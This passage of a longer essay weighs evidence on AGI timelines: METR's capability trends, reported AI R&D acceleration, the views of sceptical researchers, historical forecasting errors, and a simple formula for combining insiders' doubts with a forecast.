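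Claude Opus 4.6 is evidence against only the simpler curve, because the model with two curves gave nearly the same predictions as METR's exponential until July 2026. Testing that model requires evidence from after July, which is harder to interpret because METR's tasks were by then too easy for the best models.

### Results since the summer of 2026

METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, because few of its tasks were long enough to separate models at that level. It reported the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours". METR can add longer tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way. Difficulty could level off again over some range of lengths, in which case horizons would shoot up with little real progress, or it could rise steeply, in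 which case they would hardly move.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, which is also some evidence against the two-curve model. But models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

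Ramez Naam, who writes about technology, thinks METR's exponential trend misrepresents AI's progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI's real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. A forecaster could therefore predict METR's measure correctly and still misjudge when AI will do a researcher's job.

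Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated again. From August to October, METR examined the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, which METR considers very uncertain.

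That would be a change of slope caused by faster work on the existing technique for building models, not by a new one. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors), adds that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

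METR also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. So outsiders can't tell from the report whether a new technique contributed. The researchers who discovered the transformer published it at once, years before it changed the industry. A company that found a successor to the transformer today would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and the first public sign might be a rise in test scores.

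### Abilities that nobody was forecasting

Someone who forecasts a trend correctly may still fail to predict what the systems will be able to do. In 2016 Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at Baidu, published a table of what AI could do in *Harvard Business Review*. Its entries included finding faces in photographs and predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) points out that the table omits answering questions, understanding a text, generating images, programming and mathematics, which people regarded as the main abilities of AI nine years later.

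The power laws for predicting text could have been discovered in 2016. A forecaster who knew them could have predicted fairly accurately how the error would fall as developers used more data. But the curve would not have shown that a network with a lower error could write a computer program.

Economists have made similar mistakes by expecting future AI to be a better version of the AI they knew. Frey and Osborne, who estimated in 2013 which jobs computers might take over, assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation. Later writers, who had seen networks classify images and predict clicks, described AI as a machine for making predictions cheaply.

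Erdil concludes that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. When models score close to zero, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. For such tasks he prefers to reason from the human brain, which proves that some algorithm can do them with about as much computing power as developers already have, though developers haven't found that algorithm yet.

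Erdil then estimates when someone will find it. Evolution found the brain's algorithm with at most 10^45 calculations. On his figures, AI research had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by March 2025, and would use about 1,000 times more by the end of the decade. If the discovery is equally likely to come during each tenfold increase between the present total and evolution's, there is a 16% to 20% chance that it will come during the three increases expected by the end of the decade. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the method, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks this is too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

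This estimate of when an unknown technique will arrive uses no trend in performance, but it depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10^35 calculations were certain to be enough, the same method would give between 33% and 60% before any allowance for error. Nobody knows how many calculations a search by people would need.

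## How much weight insiders' knowledge of limits deserves

Yann LeCun ran AI research at Meta, Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and David Silver led Google DeepMind's work on programs that taught themselves to play Go and chess. Each has since started a company to pursue something he thinks LLMs lack. A forecaster who extends a chart or counts past discoveries doesn't use what such people know about the weaknesses of current systems.

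When insiders doubt a forecast, they often make three claims at once:

1. The current method lacks something, such as the ability to go on learning after training.
2. Improving the method will not supply it, so AGI needs a new technique.
3. That technique will take a certain time to arrive, perhaps ten years.

Working with the systems is the best way to find out what they lack. A developer sees failures that don't show up in any published test and knows which attempts to fix them have already fallen short. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly, because each new model fails in different ways.

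It is harder to know that a new technique is necessary, because the insider has to judge what every improvement to the current method could achieve, including improvements nobody has tried. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot compute some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They also guessed that adding layers, a modest extension, would lead nowhere, and many researchers took their book as a reason to give up on neural networks. The guess was wrong, and networks with more layers computed such functions easily once people had a good way to train them.

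Experience with an old technique is least useful for predicting when its successor will arrive. If Thane Ruthenis is right that successors usually come from a different line of technology, the people who know most about LLMs may be badly placed to see the successor coming.

### What the sceptics think is missing

LeCun wants AI to have a world model, a system that learns how the world works by observing it and can predict the results of an action. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build one at his company AMI Labs and considers LLMs a dead end. The AI news site Transformer describes his proposed design, JEPA, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. An LLM predicts the next fragment of text, whereas JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary that leaves out unimportant detail, then predicts the next summary.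 A robot running one version moved objects it had never seen.

His main evidence is that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He made this argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve predictable sequences. He repeated the point about driving on 22 November. In replies collected by NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), one reader objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that driverless taxis already carry customers.

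Both replies are fair, but much of his point still holds. Transformer's reporter needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, and they still make odd mistakes.

At the end of November LeCun added a calculation, reported by the Vietnamese site CafeF in *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* (2026). A typical LLM learns from 20 to 30 trillion fragments of text at about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has received about as much data through the optic nerves, which carry about two megabytes a second, over about 16,000 waking hours. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

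The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because equal totals don't show which kind of data intelligence requires. People blind from birth become intelligent without any of the visual data. Developers also now train their best models on images as well as text, and let them practise on tasks and learn from the results.

Experiments give better evidence on whether a network can build a world model just by predicting what comes next. In 2022 researchers trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. Others trained transformers on New York taxi directions until the networks made almost no mistakes, but found that their internal map was full of impossible routes. Performance got much worse when the researchers required detours, according to 蒋 (2026),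 in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. So a network can sometimes learn a world model this way, but it can also score well without one.

Sutskever thinks models generalise much worse than people do. In his view, simply making them larger is no longer a good strategy, and the field has returned to an "age of research", though with much bigger computers. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

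Silver wants systems to learn from their own experience. His program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and he hopes a more general version could do the same in almost any field. LLM developers already use part of this idea when they train reasoning models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. But the models still get most of their knowledge from human text, and trial and error works much less well when nobody can say what counts as success.

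Steven Byrnes, who argued with Yarrow Bouchard about how quickly a new technique could develop, emphasizes continual learning most. A person new to a field builds up knowledge and skill over years, but an LLM's weights stay fixed after training, and he doubts that notes in its context window can make up for that.

Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, thinks that LLMs alone cannot produce truly new ideas, because they can only recombine what they have stored. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines LLMs with explicit symbolic reasoning. As a demonstration, its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same problem to an ordinary LLM and got what looked to them like a similar design. Scientists had been publishing work on such structures for decades.

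Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, is less sure than any of these. He thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. In April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

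These people agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is. If world models, continual learning and learning from experience are separate requirements, AGI may need several discoveries. But they may all describe one weakness, that LLMs learn poorly from new experience, in which case a single discovery might be enough. Unclear terms make it hard to tell which is right. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to mean whatever present AI lacks, and that nobody has specified what such a model must represent.

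The disagreement also matters less if AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. Even if LeCun is right that LLMs will never drive or fold laundry as easily as people, AI could still automate programming, mathematics and much of AI research.

### A survey of 475 researchers

Doubts about scaling are common among researchers. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the state of the field by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who also surveyed 475 people (AAAI, 2025). One question asked how likely it was that "scaling up" current AI approaches would produce AGI, which Landymore, in *Tip the Scales*, describes as general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. Of those who answered that question, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

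The Decoder reports that 67% of the sample were academics, and only 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Most respondents therefore had no access to the largest models before their release, although many would have studied published models closely.

The 76% is the share of respondents who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not the probability that scaling will fail. If those respondents meant a 20% chance of success and the rest meant 60%, the group's average estimate would be about a 30% chance of success, or a 70% chance of failure.

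Even that is too high as an estimate of the chance that AGI needs a new technique. Scaling could fail to produce AGI while a series of modest changes to LLMs succeeds. Training models to reason at length was one such change, and the first reasoning models were coming out while the panel worked. Someone who expected more such changes could consistently say that scaling alone was unlikely to work and that no new technique was needed. The question also gave no date, so the answers are not direct evidence of when AGI will arrive.

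### Rutherford, Wright and Fermi

People who distrust insiders' pessimism often cite three famous mistakes, which Eliezer Yudkowsky collected in his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". In 1901, two years before his first powered flight, Wilbur Wright guessed that flight was fifty years away, as Byrnes recalled. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

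Rutherford was thinking of experiments that fired particles at atoms one by one and used far more energy than they released. That method never became a source of power. His speech annoyed Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist in London, who soon afterwards thought of another method, a reaction that would spread by itself if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Szilard didn't know which element would do this, and nobody discovered fission in uranium until the end of 1938. The first working reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech. Rutherford was right about the limits of his method and right that power would need another technique, but he was wrong to treat the absence of a known technique as evidence that there would not be one.

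Wright made his remark after a disappointing season in which the brothers' glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of many small wings and corrected their figures. Wright was discouraged because he had discovered exactly what was wrong, but that discovery was also the first step in fixing it. An insider who can describe a limit precisely may therefore be closer to removing it than one who only vaguely senses that the method isn't working.

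By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%. His forecast was not clearly a mistake, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Within a few months, experiments showed that uranium gave off enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible, and Fermi turned to working out how to produce one.

Yudkowsky argues that a forecast of "fifty years" comes from a feeling of not seeing how to do the thing, and that this feeling is the same two years before success as it is fifty years before. He does not claim that such forecasts are always wrong, since people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He adds that success depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else will overestimate how hard the remaining puzzle is. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have.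 In 2017 he roughly estimated that one graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

If he is right, a forecaster should ignore an insider's "fifty years" rather than treat it as a sign of imminent success. The forecaster would then still estimate the chance of a new technique from the record of past ones. The same applies to insiders who say two years, unless they can describe how they will develop the technique.

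### Doubters who were right

Almost any successful invention will have a mistaken doubter somewhere in its history. Suppose experts say every year that a machine is fifty years away, and it arrives fifty years after the first forecast. That forecast was exactly right, but a historian can still quote one from the final year that was wrong by 49 years, and the wrong one makes a much better story. If the machine never arrives, few people bother to collect the forecasts.

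Some doubters who were right were also insiders. Bar-Hillel, the translation pioneer whom Dreyfus credited with identifying the "first step" fallacy, argued in 1960 that programs of the time could not produce good translations without human help. His example was "The box was in the pen". A translator knows that the pen must be an enclosure for a child, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a machine all the knowledge of this kind that it would need. Machine translation remained poor for decades, and the systems that finally learned such things from text used a technique he had not foreseen. He was right that translation required this knowledge and that the methods of his day could not supply it, but wrong to the extent that he thought no machine could ever acquire it.

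In 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, a senior fusion researcher at MIT, argued that the reactors his field was working towards would be too complicated and expensive for electricity companies to want, even if the physics worked. More than forty years later, no fusion plant sells electricity. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere. Elon Musk had recently promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of that year, but this did not happen.

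Stories about insiders who claimed to know better can thus support either side, and a few chosen from memory cannot show how often doubters are right. Finding out would require collecting insiders' forecasts before knowing the results. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor suggested such a study in late 2024, covering every prediction about AI that prominent insiders had made over ten years.

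### Limits that later models passed

LeCun gave an unusually specific example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary LLMs were correctly saying what happens to the object. He could reply that describing an event is different from understanding it well enough to control a robot, and that by then his own example was in the models' training text. But he had predicted that models would fail at something they soon did, so a forecaster should put less weight on his other statements about what text cannot teach.

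In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stated his view in a form that is easier to check. He put the chance that AI would need a new paradigm at 90%, against Scott Alexander's 60%, and gave less than a 20% chance that scaling existing kinds of network would produce AGI and reliable reasoning. He also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if "GPT-10" could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh.

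Current models can take in whole novels and answer questions about the characters, and some can do much the same with video, though how subtle their answers are is debatable. Marcus is still not obliged to make a video, because he specified a model just like GPT-3 except for its size, and developers have since added training on human feedback, long reasoning and tools. He also said he would count it as a paradigm shift if LLMs became one component of a larger system with a memory for symbols that it could read and write. An LLM that keeps notes in files and runs its own programs may already meet that standard.

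Marcus underestimated how soon models would be able to do some of these things, though he may have been right that size alone would not get them there. Whatever else they needed arrived within a few years, and the trend continued. A forecaster who took "scaling isn't enough" to mean that progress was about to slow would have been wrong, even if the claim itself was correct.

Yudkowsky describes a more accurate forecast. At a conference, he asked a panel of eminent researchers, who had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely would not do within two years. After a silence, one chose Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored 50% to 60% at the time, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%. A few months later, a program reached about 70%. The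 two-year forecast seems to have held only narrowly, since programs reached about 90% in 2019.

The most recent test concerns new ideas. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, he had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. His code was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library reviewed the code and said the next day that they were confident in the result. The proof has not yet met the requirements for the problem's million-dollar prize, which are publication and two years of scrutiny.

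If the proof holds, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs only recombine what they have learned, at least in any sense that limits their usefulness. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered all the mathematics in it, which suggests that Claude's part was substantial. Cao could answer that he was talking about LLMs alone, and that Lean is the kind of symbolic system he recommends pairing them with. LeCun had already exempted mathematics. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, told AFP, "I really did not see this coming at all" (Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). His expertise gave him little warning of what a new tool would do.

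### Optimists inside the companies

Insiders also make mistakes in the other direction. Narayanan and colleagues argue that outsiders should stop deferring to industry leaders, whose record is poor. Their main example is the self-driving car, which company leaders kept promising for most of a decade. They also point to late 2024, when people who had said for years that scaling would continue suddenly began saying it was over. Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. In a later account, which Transformer quotes, he called 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Both accounts end with a return to research, but they put most of the 2010s in opposite categories.

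Narayanan and colleagues find the reasons for trusting insiders weak. Companies know about unreleased models, but rivals are so close together that this puts them a few months ahead at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Technical skill is just as common in universities, and it doesn't help much with extending a trend. Business decisions and public tolerance also affect the outcome, and engineers tend to overlook them.

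Their own judgement at the time was good. They called it premature to declare scaling dead, and they expected rapid short-term gains from letting models reason for longer. They did at least as well as the executives, despite having less inside information. The executives' information advantage may have grown since then, because companies now use unreleased models in their own research and might keep a successor to the transformer secret.

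Hassabis's forecasts show how fast an insider's estimate can move. In December 2025 he thought AGI was 5 to 10 years away, which implied roughly 2030 to 2035. Earlier in 2026 he said three to five years. By October, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it within two to three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer". In ten months, the far end of his range moved forward by about six years. He sets a demanding standard for AGI, the full range of human cognition. He proposes testing whether an AI with only the knowledge available in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

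The forecast moved by six years in ten months, partly because of progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It was sensible to learn from that progress, but someone whose forecast moves that much should have given a much wider range to begin with, and probably still should.

Others expect even faster progress. Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, said in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, and in late November Meta's head of AI estimated a little over a year. Those forecasts will be easy to check by mid-2028, if people can agree on what superintelligence means. Many earlier forecasts were too vague to score. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2023 that within two or three years an AI might seem, in an hour's conversation, like a generally well-educated person. That arguably came true, but it is far short of AGI by most definitions.

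The best comparison using scored forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included AI specialists and superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions but mostly no special knowledge of AI. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the specialists gave an average chance of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%.

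Knowledge of AI therefore helped, although both groups underestimated progress. The evidence is limited to four measures, all of them test scores, which have risen faster than AI's usefulness in many jobs. The result supports trusting specialists over generalists on what AI will soon be able to do, but it doesn't show that specialists can predict when a new technique will arrive.

Their dates for distant events are much less stable. In a survey of 352 researchers published in 2017, the typical respondent expected machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Respondents who were asked about every occupation instead of every task typically said 121 years. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, so the 77-year difference suggests that the respondents had no worked-out model of either. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023, and between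 those surveys the typical date moved from 2060 to 2047 for every task and from 2164 to 2116 for every occupation.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts. All five had shortened their estimates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. A detailed account of the technology also doesn't always lead to a later date. In Epoch AI's review of formal models of when advanced AI would arrive, the models built to describe how AI progress works gave earlier dates than those based on the record of similar cases.

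### Money and specialities

Narayanan and colleagues think commercial interest is the main reason to discount insiders. When Sutskever was at OpenAI, praising scaling helped the company raise money. Now that he runs a smaller company, he has to persuade investors that it can compete with less computing power, so it suits him to say that scaling has run out.

The same applies to most of the sceptics. AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised more than a billion dollars, and so has World Labs, another company that builds world models. Those investments would make no sense if LLMs were about to become AGI. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds. Academics have a milder interest. They can't afford to train the largest models, but they could compete if progress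 came to depend on ideas again. Narayanan and colleagues, who were all at Princeton, list this among the benefits of an end to scaling.

Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and people who believe that LLMs are a dead end would naturally start companies to do something else. Insiders provide useful evidence when they speak or act against their interest. Hassabis's company sells LLMs, yet he gives an even chance that one or two big ideas are missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. LeCun concedes that LLMs are very good at programming and mathematics. Hassabis has also admitted that he uses urgent language partly to make governments pay attention, so even his short forecasts may not be pure predictions.

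Specialisation may distort judgement more than money does. LeCun made his name in computer vision and thinks AI needs to learn from seeing. Silver worked for years on learning through trial and error and thinks AI needs more of it. Marcus has argued for symbols throughout his career, and put the chance that AI would need them at 80%. Each knows one remedy well enough to judge what it could add, but is a poor judge of whether something else would work instead. People who build LLMs have the opposite problem. They mostly work on tasks that a program can mark, where progress is fastest, and may underrate everything else.

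### Combining insiders' doubts with a forecast

A forecaster can use what insiders know without accepting their dates. Let p be the chance that AGI needs a new technique. Insiders can inform p, and other evidence can supply the rest:

chance of AGI = (1 − p) × A + p × B × C

Here A is the chance that AGI arrives in the period if no new technique is needed, B is the chance that the new technique appears in time if one is needed, and C is the chance that it then proves to be enough and matures before the period ends. Illustrative figures for a five-year period are 60% for A, 36% for B and 50% for C. The figure for B is the chance that Lindy's law gives for another advance as revolutionary as the transformer. The figure for C is generous, because a technique that appears in the fourth year has only one year to mature.

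The last column of the table replaces the 36% with 5%, to represent an insider who is also confident that the new technique is far off.

| Chance that a new technique is needed | AGI within five years | The same, if the technique is probably far off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 54% |
| 50% | 39% | 31% |
| 90% | 22% | 8% |

Hassabis's even odds give a 39% chance of AGI within five years, and a forecaster as sure as Marcus was in 2022 gets 22%. Accepting the sceptics' case almost completely therefore cuts the forecast by more than half, but still leaves AGI somewhat more likely than rolling a six. The forecast falls to 8% only if the forecaster also believes that the technique is far off, and insiders have shown little ability to judge that.

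A very low forecast requires extraordinary confidence that the sceptics are right. Even if a new technique had no chance of arriving in time, p would have to exceed 99.8% to bring the total down to Bouchard's 0.1%. Someone could instead reject the 60% by arguing that LLMs would need much longer than five years even if they were the right technique. That is a separate claim, and the natural way to test it is against the trends in AI performance.

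How far insiders' opinions should move p depends on how likely they would be to hold those opinions even if no new technique were needed. Suppose a forecaster starts with p at 50% and then reads the AAAI survey, and that a majority that large would appear 90% of the time when a new technique is needed. If it would also appear 60% of the time when one isn't needed, because researchers tend to underrate current methods, p rises only to 60% and the forecast falls from 39% to 35%. If it would appear only 10% of the time when one isn't needed, p rises to 90% and the forecast falls to 22%. The limits that models have passed since 2022 suggest that researchers often doubt current methods too much, so the smaller change seems more accurate.

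The forecaster should also avoid counting the same doubt several times. LeCun, Marcus and most of the survey's respondents have read the same papers and seen the same failures, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred people who formed their views independently. An insider who reports a new experiment, such as the one with the taxi directions, adds more evidence than another who agrees with the majority.
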